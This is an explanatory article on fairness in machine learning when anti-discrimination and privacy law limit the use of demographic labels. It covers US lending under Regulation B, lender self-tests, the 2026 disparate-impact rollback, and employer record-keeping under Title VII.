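# Fairness in machine learning when the law limits the use of demographic labels

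## What demographic labels are for, and how the law can withhold them

Fairness in machine learning is the study of how predictive models treat different groups of people and how to correct unjustified differences in that treatment. These models are used to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a place in a medical programme. They learn from records of past cases, and they can reject members of one group more often than another, or make more mistakes about them, without anyone intending it.

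Most methods in the field assume a demographic label for each person, meaning a recorded value of a protected attribute. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex, religion or age, on which the law forbids discrimination. Research datasets usually contain these labels, but companies and agencies often lack them. Some are not allowed to ask for them, others hold them but are not allowed to use them in decisions, and people can decline to answer. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of 14% for the share of teenage Meta users who share a complete profile. But much of the difficulty comes from anti-discrimination and privacy law. The rules that forbid a lender to disadvantage a group can also prevent it from checking whether it does.

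### Four uses of a label

*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) describes several points at which fairness work uses demographic labels. The simplest use is measuring gaps between groups. An analyst runs the model on test cases, sorts the cases by label and compares the groups' approval rates or error rates. The model never needs to read the labels, which can be kept in a separate file.

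Developers can also use labels to constrain training. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average loss over all examples, where loss is a number that grows with the model's mistakes. A small group contributes little to that average. A developer can add a penalty that rises with the gap between groups, or give extra weight to combinations of group and outcome that are rarer in the data than they would be if group and outcome were unrelated. Both techniques need labels for the training examples, but the finished model can run without them.

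Adjusting decisions after a model has produced its scores is more demanding, because it requires a demographic label for every new applicant at the moment of decision. Suppose a model scores applicants from 0 to 100 and a lender approves everyone above 60. Lowering the cut-off to 55 for one group can equalize approval rates without changing the model, but the lender must know which applicants belong to that group.

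Finally, a developer who has trained many models often finds several with nearly the same accuracy but different gaps between groups, and can use labels to choose among them. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how US lenders do this. A few described building thousands of candidate models and picking the fairest within a performance tolerance of 1–2%. Most reported a cruder search in which they remove one input, retrain, and see whether the gap shrinks.

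### Two standards of fairness

A parity criterion requires some rate to be equal across groups. The best-known one, demographic parity, concerns the rate of positive decisions, such as approvals. Tomar measures departures from it as

gap = max over a of P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) − min over a of P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a)

where Ŷ = 1 stands for a positive decision and A for the person's group. A gap of zero is full parity. Other parity criteria put a different rate in the same place. Equalized odds, for instance, compares how often the model approves people who would repay, and how often it approves people who would default.

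Max-min fairness looks at the level of the worst-served group instead of the distance between groups. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, take the idea from the political philosopher John Rawls and define the fair model as

ĥ = arg max over h of [ min over s of U(s, h) ]

where U(s, h) is the average utility, for example the accuracy, of model h for people in group s.

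The two standards can rank the same models differently. Suppose a service has an error rate of 5% for the majority group and 25% for the minority group. Raising the majority's error rate to 25% would achieve parity in errors but help nobody, and it would not count as an improvement under max-min fairness. Lowering the rates to 2% and 24% would count as a max-min improvement, although it would widen the gap from 20 points to 22.

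The literature calls the first kind of change levelling down, and it occurs in practice. On four prediction tasks built from US census survey data, Tomar set a different cut-off for each group to reach equalized odds. Accuracy fell by 13.3 percentage points both for the whole population and for the worst-served combination of race and sex. Among the cases where the method narrowed a race or sex gap, only 1.7% stayed within one point of the accuracy of ordinary training, so an auditor who required a minimum accuracy would have rejected most of these models.

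Researchers define Rawlsian max-min fairness in different ways. Wang and colleagues formalize it as minimizing the variance of the groups' average utilities, which is close to parity because a model that serves every group equally badly has zero variance. Lahoti and colleagues' definition has a practical advantage when labels are missing. Computing a parity gap requires knowing who belongs to which group, but a developer can aim to protect the worst-served group without identifying it, for example by protecting every group above a minimum size, as distributionally robust optimization (DRO) does.

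### Three kinds of legal limit

The law can withhold labels in different ways. It can ban organizations from collecting them, as Regulation B, the main US rule on credit discrimination, does for most lending outside mortgages. It can let an organization hold labels but forbid it to use them in decisions about people. It can also allow labels to be processed only under certain conditions, such as explicit consent or a permitted purpose, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does for ethnicity, religion, health and some other attributes.

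In US law, the ban on using demographic labels to make decisions comes from the doctrine of disparate treatment, which covers treating a person differently because of a protected attribute. The UNC School of Government's *Anti-Discrimination Law Under the Second Trump Administration* (2025) gives the example of an employer who says he dislikes having women in the workplace and will hire a man. Liability does not require intent of that kind. According to *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), disparate treatment also occurs, to a first approximation, whenever a model takes group membership as an input and treats people differently based on it.

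Disparate impact is the companion doctrine for neutral practices. A rule that never mentions sex may still burden women more than men, and it is unlawful if the organization lacks a sufficient justification. Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022), in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*, describe how such a case proceeds. The plaintiff identifies a specific policy and uses expert statistics to show that it disproportionately burdens a protected group. The defendant may answer that the policy serves a legitimate business necessity. The plaintiff can still respond that the defendant refused a less discriminatory alternative. Both the opening claim and the comparison with an alternative require group statistics, and therefore demographic labels or estimates of them. An organization subject to both doctrines thus has reason to know its applicants' race while keeping that information out of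 its decisions.

Federal agencies have stopped much of their enforcement of disparate impact since 2025. An executive order in April 2025 told all agencies to give it low priority (Federal Register, 2025). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending, dropped the doctrine from its credit rules in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). By August the Federal Trade Commission had also ended its enforcement (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026). But two organizations sued over the CFPB's rule in October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). Employers still face liability under the employment statute, Title VII, unless Congress or the Supreme Court changes the law, according to the law firm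 Crowell & Moring's note *President Trump Issues Executive Order Deprioritizing Disparate Impact Theory of Discrimination*.

The table shows which uses of recorded labels each kind of limit blocks.

| Legal limit | Measuring a gap | Constraining training | Adjusting decisions afterwards | Choosing among finished models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on collecting the label | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
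| Ban on deciding by the label | Allowed | Disputed | Blocked | Usually allowed |
| Conditions on processing the label | Allowed if conditions are met | Allowed if conditions are met | Allowed if conditions are met | Allowed if conditions are met |

Group-specific cut-offs use the applicant's label in the decision, so a ban on using labels to decide rules them out most clearly. Even here the law varies, and *Identities are not Interchangeable* (2025) notes that US constitutional law gives government more room to use sex than to use race. The law on training with labels is unsettled because the label shapes the model but is not an input when the model makes decisions. The lenders in Black and colleagues' interviews mostly avoid training with labels. Many leave the labels with a separate compliance team, which tests the finished model. One lender lets its modellers query an automatic bias estimator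 during development but caps the number of queries because, an interviewee explained, 150 rounds of adjustment would in effect give the modellers the demographic information indirectly. The line between choosing among models and training with labels therefore depends partly on how often modellers check for bias.

The number of missing labels also matters. Tomar hid varying shares of the labels from training but kept the full set for evaluation and selection. As long as some training labels remained, the audit's recommended method changed less often than it did when Tomar reran the audit with complete labels. With none left, the training methods that rely on labels became equivalent to empirical risk minimization (ERM). The result is reassuring when only some training labels are missing, but it doesn't apply to a ban on collection, which would also remove the labels used for measurement.

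### Why deleting the race column does not make a model blind

An obvious way to comply with a ban on using a protected attribute in decisions is to delete it from the model's inputs, which researchers call fairness through unawareness. This fails when other features, called proxies, carry the same information. A first name on a CV indicates sex, and a surname or a postcode often indicates ethnicity. A proxy can also be a combination of items that are harmless individually. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) mentions browsing histories, which can reveal gender.

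A model can come to rely on a proxy for race without anyone planning it. Training strengthens whatever patterns reduce errors on past cases. If past outcomes differed by race, and racial composition differs by postcode, then postcode helps to predict the outcomes and training gives it weight. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) calls this problem redundant encoding. It argues that deleting the fields for sex and romantic interest from a Facebook profile would almost surely fail to hide that a user is gay. The paper also connects the problem to redlining, the older practice of refusing financial services to whole neighbourhoods because the residents are poor or people of colour.

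Deleting the proxies as well is difficult. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness* (2023) reports an experiment in which researchers removed sex or race from standard datasets, and in one dataset also removed the features highly correlated with it. Classifiers could still predict the missing attribute well from the remaining features, and the extra deletions made the classifiers worse at their actual task. According to Black and colleagues, US lenders still screen for proxies, and some sort candidate features into red, yellow and green lists. Part of that screening involves checking how strongly a feature correlates with race or sex, which requires labels or estimates of them.

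### The dispute over blindness

The case for withholding labels is still serious. A loan officer who does not know an applicant's religion cannot hold it against the applicant. An outsider can also check that a form has no question about religion far more easily than they can check that a company uses the answers only for good purposes. Kumar and colleagues recount that when the Federal Reserve decided in 2003 to keep the US ban on asking, its first reason was that creditors might use the information to discriminate. The executive order of 2025 adds the principle that the law should treat people as individuals and not as components of a group, and it objects that disparate-impact liability "all but requires" businesses to consider race.

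These arguments are strongest when the danger is a prejudiced person who reacts to the label itself, and weaker when a model can reconstruct the label from proxies or makes errors about a group for reasons unrelated to prejudice. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, found such errors when they examined 79,251 personal loans from 2019 at a US online lending platform whose underwriting excluded race and gender. If the platform had priced risk correctly, each group's loans should have earned roughly similar returns. Loans to women earned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%; loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, against 8.3–8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. They then rebuilt a blind risk model from the platform's input data. It underestimated Black borrowers' risk of default and overestimated women's, so women were paying too much for their actual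 risk.

Adding race and gender to the model corrected both errors, but using such a model would be unlawful. It would also have lowered approval rates for Black applicants by 3 percentage points and raised them by 1.5 points for women. The study thus supports the claim that leaving out race and gender distorts risk estimates, but it does not imply that the distortion always disadvantages minorities. It covers one lender, and the risk model is a reconstruction. It does show clearly how hard such errors are to detect from the outside. On AUC, a common measure of how well a model ranks risky borrowers above safe ones, the blind model scored 0.665 and the corrected one 0.667. The difference between the groups was detectable only because the loan data included estimates of each borrower's race and gender, based on names and addresses.

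### What an overall error rate leaves open

Simple arithmetic explains why a total can hide so much. Take 1,000 users of the service described above, 900 from the majority and 100 from the minority, with error rates of 5% and 25%. The model makes 45 errors about the majority and 25 about the minority, 70 in all:

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 25% = 4.5% + 2.5% = 7%

Without labels, an analyst sees only the 7%. Writing m for the majority's error rate and n for the minority's, both in percent, the analyst knows that 0.9m + 0.1n = 7, or

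n = 70 − 9m

Neither rate can fall below zero. If the model makes no errors about the majority, then m = 0 and n = 70, because all 70 errors concern the 100 minority users. If it makes no errors about the minority, then n = 0 and m is about 7.8. Any minority error rate from 0% to 70% is therefore consistent with the same total.

Tracking the total over time does not help much either. Suppose an update reduces the errors about the majority to 27 but raises the errors about the minority to 33. The overall error rate improves from 7% to 6%, while the minority's rate worsens from 25% to 33%. The calculation also assumes that the analyst knows the minority's share of users. If that share is unknown, the minority could be a group of 70 people, with one of the 70 errors about each of them.

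Outside data can narrow the range. Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Internal Data*, consider a bank that knows its applicants' savings and occupations but not their ethnicity, while census tables show how occupation and ethnicity are related. Their method computes the approval gap under the joint distributions of all three variables that fit both sources, to find the lowest and highest possible values. In 25,000 simulated cases, the true value always lay between the two. Averaging the gap over all the possibilities gave an estimate that was almost exactly right on average across the simulations, but its errors had a spread of about 15 percentage points, so it could easily miss by 10 points or more for any single model. The experiments used only three yes-or-no variables, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables.

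## US lending: Regulation B and the ban on asking about race and sex

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 bars lenders from discriminating in any part of a credit transaction. It originally covered only sex and marital status, and Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and a few other grounds in 1976. The Act does not expressly forbid lenders to ask about these characteristics. The ban on asking comes from Regulation B, which the Federal Reserve Board wrote to carry out the Act and the CFPB took over in 2011. A regulator could therefore lift the ban without Congress, and the Board twice proposed to do so.

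### What a lender may and may not ask

Section 1002.5(b) of Regulation B, published in the CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, bars creditors from asking about the race, colour, religion, national origin or sex of an applicant, or of anyone else in connection with the transaction. The ban covers car loans, credit cards, student loans and personal loans. The CFPB amended other parts of Regulation B in 2026 but left the ban in place. Its July 2026 examination manual, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2026), still states that lenders may not request or collect this information.

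Lenders may ask about some, but not all, of the traits on which ECOA forbids discrimination. They may ask an applicant's age, and a statistically validated credit scoring system may use age as a predictor if it does not count old age against anyone. Lenders may also ask about immigration status. They may ask about marital status when a loan is joint or secured, but not for most individual unsecured loans. Lenders may include titles such as "Ms." and "Mr." on an application form if they tell applicants that choosing one is optional. A car lender can therefore measure its approval gap by age from its own records, but it needs another source of data to measure the gap by race.

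Regulation B has exceptions. A lender may collect the information when a court or an enforcement agency requires it, such as under an order or a settlement with a state attorney general. It may ask when it needs the answer to decide who is eligible for a special purpose credit programme, which lends to a group that has particular difficulty getting credit. It may also ask as part of a self-test, a study of its own compliance with the law. By far the largest exception is for mortgages.

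### Mortgage lenders have to ask

For loans to buy or refinance the borrower's main home, Regulation B instead requires the lender to ask for the applicant's ethnicity, race, sex, marital status and age, according to the CFPB's *§ 1002.13 Information for monitoring purposes*. The applicant may decline to answer, but the lender must then record the refusal and note ethnicity, race and sex as far as possible from the applicant's appearance or surname. The lender must also tell applicants that it will do this.

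The requirement dates from 1977. In 1989 Congress extended similar reporting to home improvement loans through the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, which requires lenders to report application data to the government. The Federal Reserve Board's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2003) explains that these records let enforcement agencies monitor whether mortgage lenders comply with ECOA.

Regulation B lets mortgage lenders put the questions about race and sex on the application form, where underwriters can read the answers, but separately prohibits lenders from using the answers in the decision. In other consumer credit, the same regulation treats an underwriter's knowledge of race as a danger in itself. Both positions are hard to defend on principle, since a prejudiced loan officer could do as much harm with a mortgage as with a car loan. The difference has more to do with history, because mortgage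 discrimination was already a specific concern when the Board wrote the rules in the 1970s.

Mandatory collection still leaves gaps, because people who apply by post or through a website without video can skip the questions, and the lender can't see them to fill in the answers. A loan officer's guess is also less reliable than an applicant's own answer. Even so, a mortgage lender, unlike a credit card company, can start from a mostly labelled dataset.

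### Why the Federal Reserve kept the ban

In 1995, the Board first proposed letting other lenders record the information. Regulators were then revising the rules for assessing whether banks serve their local communities, and there was particular concern about loans to small businesses and small farms. Most commenters opposed the change. The Board withdrew the proposal in December 1996, citing the subject's political sensitivity, and left the matter to Congress.

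The Federal Reserve Board raised the question again in 1998, because the Justice Department and some bank regulators continued to report anecdotal evidence of discrimination in small-business and other credit. Its second proposal, *Equal Credit Opportunity* (August 1999), would have let lenders choose whether to collect race, sex and the other characteristics for any non-mortgage product. Lenders that collected them would have had to tell applicants that answering was optional and that neither an answer nor a refusal would affect the decision.

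More than 600 commenters addressed this part of the proposal. Its supporters included the Justice Department, the housing department, most federal financial regulators, small-business associations, consumer advocates and a few banks. They argued that the data would help lenders and agencies detect discrimination. Most focused on small-business loans, and most thought mandatory collection would work better than voluntary. Consumer groups often backed the voluntary version as a first step and asked for common standards like those for mortgages.

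Most of the lending industry wanted to keep the ban. Lenders expected that once collecting the data became legal, they would be pressured to do it and then sued on the basis of unreliable figures. They also expected a costly mandate to collect the data. They worried that customers offended by the questions would go to a competitor that didn't ask them. Some commenters argued that the ban worked, and others objected that the questions invaded applicants' privacy.

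In 2003 the Board kept the general ban, citing the risk of misuse. A lender might, for example, ask the questions only of selected applicants. The Board also doubted that voluntary data would be reliable without common standards.

The risk of misuse is a reason to ban collection, or at least to strictly control who sees the data. Concern about reliability supports a ban only if the alternative is voluntary collection. Requiring lenders to collect the data using common definitions would address that concern, and many of the proposal's supporters preferred this approach. The Board did not require collection for non-mortgage credit, but it accepted that lenders should be able to check their own compliance and created the self-test exception for that purpose.

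Some members of Congress had argued that the Board had no power to lift the ban. ECOA lists a few questions that lenders may ask, which they took to mean that all others were forbidden. The Board disagreed. It read the Act as listing those questions because lenders may use the answers in their decisions, such as marital status when it affects property rights. The Act forbids discrimination, and the ban on asking is only one way to prevent it.

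### Does blindness reduce discrimination when a model decides?

The Board assumed that lenders who cannot see a characteristic are less likely to act on it. Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, tested whether this holds for gender in non-mortgage lending when a model makes the decision. They trained credit models on a large public dataset from a global fintech lender, which includes each borrower's gender. They simulated several legal regimes that differed in what the lender could do with gender data, and compared discrimination, predictive quality and profit across them.

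Prohibiting the use of gender, as US law does, substantially increased gender discrimination and slightly lowered profits. Machine-learning models discriminated less than logistic regression, an older statistical method. The increase in logistic regression came from the missing gender variable itself, while in the machine-learning models it came from changes in which features training built and selected when gender was left out.

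The study also tested several remedies. Rebalancing the training data between men and women reduced discrimination, as did taking gender gaps into account when choosing the model's settings, with varying losses in accuracy and profit. Estimating each applicant's gender from other information reduced discrimination further, with a negligible effect on predictive quality and a small gain in profit. All of these remedies need recorded or estimated gender at some stage, so a ban on collecting it prevents lenders from using most of them.

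This evidence comes from one lender's data and simulated decisions. As in most studies of past loans, repayment is known only for people who received one. The evidence also covers only gender, and the result may not carry over to race, since the corrected model in Coots and colleagues' study would have approved more women but fewer Black applicants.

### Small-business loans from 2028

Supporters of the 1999 proposal cared most about small-business credit. In Section 1071 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress amended ECOA to make lenders collect and report data on credit applications from women-owned, minority-owned and small businesses. Implementation has taken more than 15 years. The CFPB (2026) published its latest version of the rule on 1 May 2026, with a compliance date of 1 January 2028.

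Lenders above a loan-volume threshold will have to ask whether a business is minority-owned or women-owned, and ask for the ethnicity, race and sex of its principal owners. Smaller lenders may collect the same information voluntarily if they follow the same procedures. This requirement addresses much of the Board's old objection to voluntary data, because smaller lenders cannot use their own definitions or choose which applicants to ask.

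The statute also bars underwriters and other employees who help decide on an application from seeing the answers, where feasible. If a lender concludes that an underwriter needs access, it must tell the applicant. Small-business lending will thus fall between the two older systems, with mandatory labels that the decision-makers usually cannot see.

| Type of credit | May the lender ask about race and sex? | Who may see the answers? |
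|---|---|---|
| Mortgage to buy or refinance a main home | Must ask | Underwriters may see them but not use them |
| Small-business credit from larger lenders, from 2028 | Must ask | Staff who do not decide on the application, where feasible |
| Car loans, credit cards, student loans, personal loans | No, apart from self-tests and a few other exceptions | In a self-test, only the people who run it |

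### How a self-test works

For the loans in the last row, the self-test is the main lawful way to ask applicants directly about race or sex. Suppose a car lender wants to know whether its branches treat Black and White applicants alike. Under the Board's 2003 guidance, it should begin with a written plan that sets out the test's purpose and method, the region and type of loan, the start and end dates, and who will analyse the data, such as the audit department.

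The lender can then ask real applicants these questions, even during the application process. It must tell them that they do not have to answer, that it is asking to monitor its compliance with ECOA, and that federal law forbids it to discriminate based on their answer or their refusal to answer. It must also tell them if it intends to fill in missing answers based on their appearance or surname.

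The lender must keep the answers out of the application and loan files. Only the people conducting the test may use them, and not for credit decisions or unrelated purposes such as marketing. The lender should analyse the data promptly and keep the records for at least 25 months after the test ends.

If the test shows that a violation is more likely than not, the lender must act to keep its legal protection. The CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* requires the lender to identify the policy or practice that probably caused the violation, assess how far the problem extends, and take steps that are reasonably likely to fix it. Depending on the case, the lender might offer credit to people it wrongly rejected, compensate them, change its policies or retrain staff. Taking these steps is not an admission of a violation.

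In return, the lender gets a legal privilege. Government agencies cannot obtain the results in an ECOA examination, and neither agencies nor applicants can use them in an ECOA lawsuit. Without the privilege, a lender that finds discrimination has produced evidence against itself. A class action under the Act can bring punitive damages of up to $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is lower, plus compensation for actual losses. During the 1999 consultation, some lenders told the Board they would probably not collect the data without such protection.

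The privilege does not cover the fact that a test took place, or its method, scope and dates. A lender loses the privilege if it voluntarily publishes any of the results or cites them in its own defence, so it cannot advertise good results while keeping bad ones privileged. After a court has found a violation, or the lender has admitted one, the results can also be used to help determine the penalty.

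The exception also excludes the easiest form of testing. A self-test must create information that the lender could not derive from its existing records, and the CFPB's commentary states that a statistical analysis of existing loan files does not qualify. A lender can estimate race from the names and addresses in its files, with a method such as BISG, without asking applicants, but it probably cannot claim the privilege for the results. Lenders must therefore choose between following a good deal of procedure to get better labels and legal protection, or using rougher labels with little procedure and no protection from this rule.

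### What the exception allows a modeller to do

The self-test rules clearly allow one of the four uses of labels, measurement, and clearly forbid group-specific cut-offs. They are less clear about training a new model with the answers or using the answers to choose among candidate models. The Board allowed other uses of the data when they are necessary for corrective action, so a lender that found a likely violation might argue that retraining the model is the remedy. A lender with no such finding has a weaker case, because it would be using the data for product development.

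The results may also be wrong because applicants can refuse to answer. Suppose 1,000 Black applicants apply and the lender approves 600 of them. If 400 of the approved applicants answer the question but only 100 of the rejected ones do, the test will show 400 approvals among 500 people, a rate of 80% instead of the true 60%. If the lender also approves 80% of White applicants, and approved and rejected White applicants answer at the same rate, the data will not show the gap of 20 percentage points. Although applicants usually answer before they know the decision, those who expect a rejection may be more reluctant to disclose their race. Inferring the missing answers from appearance or surname reduces this problem but introduces other errors.

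A survey of applicants also misses people who never applied. Lenders can study how staff treat people before they apply by sending testers of different races or sexes who pose as customers with similar finances, then comparing their treatment. This requires no labels for real customers, and the privilege covers it too. It is better suited to testing conversations in a branch than to testing an automated model.

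### The rule of April 2026

Regulation B used to call disparate impact the "effects test". The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed this test. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the Federal Reserve. Regulation B now provides that ECOA does not recognize disparate-impact liability. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on its proposal and adopted it unchanged.

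The legal dispute is over whether ECOA, as Congress enacted it, allows disparate-impact claims. The Supreme Court has accepted such claims under the employment statute and the Fair Housing Act, where it found language about the effects of a practice. The CFPB argues that ECOA has no such language, since it only forbids discriminating against an applicant "on the basis of" race, sex and the other grounds. When the Board adopted the effects test in 1977, it relied on the legislative history. A 1976 Senate report said that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices and should use the employment cases as a guide.

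*CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B*, from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, argues that the CFPB has gone against 50 years of consistent practice by Congress, courts and regulators. It traces the change to Executive Order 14281 of April 2025, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims, so the courts may disagree with the CFPB.

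The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations filed the October lawsuit that Rouzer reported. The case is in federal court in Massachusetts, and Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* counts it as the second against the rule. The plaintiffs also object to two other changes. One narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, which now covers only statements that would lead a reasonable person to expect worse treatment because of race, sex or another protected ground. The other stops for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for a special purpose credit programme, which also removes a lawful reason for asking about those attributes.

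Mortgages are less affected, because the Fair Housing Act is a separate statute and the Supreme Court recognized disparate-impact claims under it in 2015. Mortgage borrowers can therefore challenge neutral policies, and their demographic labels are recorded. For car loans and credit cards, lenders generally cannot record race, and the main federal regulation on credit discrimination no longer recognizes disparate-impact claims, for which those records would be most useful.

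### Does a test for disparate impact still count as a self-test?

The April rule creates a problem for lenders that want to keep testing. A self-test must be designed and used specifically to determine compliance with ECOA or Regulation B. The commentary excludes tests of compliance with other laws, and when a test has several purposes, only the part that concerns ECOA qualifies. If ECOA does not cover disparate impact, a study that looks only for disparate impact may no longer measure compliance with ECOA.

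The permission to ask depends on the same definition as the privilege. A lender may ask about race only for a self-test that meets the regulation's requirements. If a study of disparate impact falls outside the definition, a lender that asks applicants about their race for such a study could be breaking the ban.

Lenders still have good arguments for using the exception. Statistics can also reveal disparate treatment, which remains illegal. If a branch rejects Black applicants more often than White applicants with the same income and credit history, staff may be applying the rules unevenly. The CFPB's July manual drops the examination procedures on disparate impact but still calls for statistical analysis, whenever appropriate, in deciding what to examine. A lender that designs its test to compare similar applicants therefore has a strong claim to the exception. The privilege also rests on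 the statute, and the US Code's *Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* (2021) ties it to compliance with ECOA itself. If a court held that the Act covers disparate impact, a test for it would fit the definition again.

The manual's passage on self-tests repeats the definition without addressing tests for disparate impact, so it does not settle the matter. The uncertainty is greatest for lenders that rely on models. A model that applies one formula to everyone and has no race input usually gives similar applicants similar scores, so a test for unequal treatment may find nothing. The formula could still burden one group without good reason, which would be disparate impact.

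### State law still asks about effects

Many lenders still have to consider disparate impact, because state law may hold them liable for it. Fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance on 17 September 2026 affirming that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable in lending and other fields, according to *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026). Earlier, in July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. The state alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact, and that it had disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average default rate at an applicant's college as an input. The federal ban on asking about race and sex covers student loans, so a company in Earnest's position would have to use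 estimated labels for such tests or qualify for the self-test exception.

In December 2025, New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule that covers home lending. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it on 3 September 2026. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) describes the complaint. The association claims that the rule lets plaintiffs challenge a lender's policy using national, state or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, without showing that the gap is large or statistically meaningful. The association also claims that the rule requires lenders to prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed. It argues that the surest way for lenders to avoid liability would be to make race-conscious decisions, which federal law forbids. No judge had ruled on these claims when Romero's report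 appeared.

This association's members are mortgage lenders, who already record race and sex. Their complaint is mainly about what they are allowed to do once they find a gap. A lender could drop a requirement that predicts repayment poorly and excludes many minority applicants, which would change the policy for everyone. Approving particular applicants because of their race would be disparate treatment. The association's argument is strongest if the rule pushes lenders towards approving applicants because of race, and weaker if a change of policy is enough to satisfy the state. If plaintiffs can rely on census figures, a lender without demographic labels is no safer from a claim and has less evidence to answer one.

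The federal privilege for a lender's self-test results does not apply to a lawsuit brought only under a state's fair lending statute, so a court in such a case could order the lender to hand over the results. Regulation B does let lenders collect applicants' race and sex when a state regulation, order or settlement requires it for monitoring or enforcing compliance with anti-discrimination law. A state that wants car or student lenders to test their models against applicants' own answers could therefore require the lenders to ask.

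## US hiring: employers record race and sex but may not decide by them

A US employer, unlike a car lender, may ask applicants for their race and sex and keep the answers. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, forbids employers from treating people differently because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It does not ban questions about these characteristics, and federal rules have long required larger employers to record race and sex. Employers face legal difficulty when they want to use these records to change who gets hired.

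### Where the records come from

Since 1966, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has required companies with at least 100 employees to file an annual form called the EEO-1. Companies report how many men and women, and how many people of each race and ethnicity, work in each of ten broad job categories (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). Federal contractors must file if they have at least 50 employees.

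The EEO-1 counts employees, not applicants, so it is little use for testing a hiring model. If 30% of a company's engineers are women, the form does not show whether women made up 15% or 50% of applicants. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal agencies adopted in 1978, require employers to keep applicant records that show how their selection procedures affect each sex, race and ethnic group. The usual measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, the Guidelines' term for the statistical side of disparate impact. The employer must then validate the procedure, for example by showing with data that higher scorers do the job better.

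Most employers collect race and sex on a voluntary form that they keep separate from the application. When an employee declines to answer, the EEO-1 instructions let the employer fill in race and sex from other records or from appearance. Nobody sees an online applicant, so when an applicant declines, the entry usually stays blank. As with a lender's self-test, these blanks can hide a gap between groups if people who decline fare differently from people who answer.

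### Record-keeping duties under review

On 21 July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose abolishing the EEO-1. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the form may promote racial stereotyping and encourage employers to discriminate in order to diversify their workforce (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). The proposal also describes the data as unnecessary for enforcing the law. A group of former officials warned that without the form, the EEOC would find it harder to investigate complaints and employers would lose industry figures that can give early warning of discrimination (Bricker, *EEOC Votes To Rescind Data Reporting Requirements*).

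The duty to file continues until the EEOC adopts a final rule. The law firm Seyfarth notes that current regulations set a deadline of 30 September each year. But Littler, another law firm, reports that the filing portal did not open as expected in May 2026, leaving it unclear whether employers would have to report their 2025 figures.

Abolishing the form would not end the duty to keep applicant records. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, tells its members that the Uniform Guidelines would still require enough demographic data to assess disparate impact. But the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion of 9 June, acknowledges that the Guidelines remain in effect but concludes that they are unconstitutional. By late October the EEOC had asked the White House to review a proposal to rescind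 them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

If both sets of rules disappear, employers will no longer have to record race and sex, though they will still be allowed to. Many would have reason to continue. The law firm Jackson Lewis observes that employers use workforce data to test AI-assisted hiring systems and to judge their risk of being sued. But a record that reveals a gap between groups can help a plaintiff, and Title VII has no equivalent of the privilege that protects a lender's self-test. Employers also have to consider how the EEOC will view their use of the data. In 2025 Lucas warned companies not to use the figures they report "to facilitate unlawful employment discrimination" (Morgan Lewis, 2026).

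### The 1991 ban and the New Haven firefighters

In the 1980s, many state employment offices converted job seekers' scores on a federal aptitude test into percentiles within each person's racial group. A Black and a White applicant with the same number of correct answers could therefore receive different scores. Congress ended the practice in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which bars employers from adjusting scores, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

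The same Act added disparate impact to the text of Title VII. The Supreme Court had already recognized the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) notes. An employer must therefore be able to justify a test that puts one group at a disadvantage, but it may not remove the disadvantage by adding points to that group's scores.

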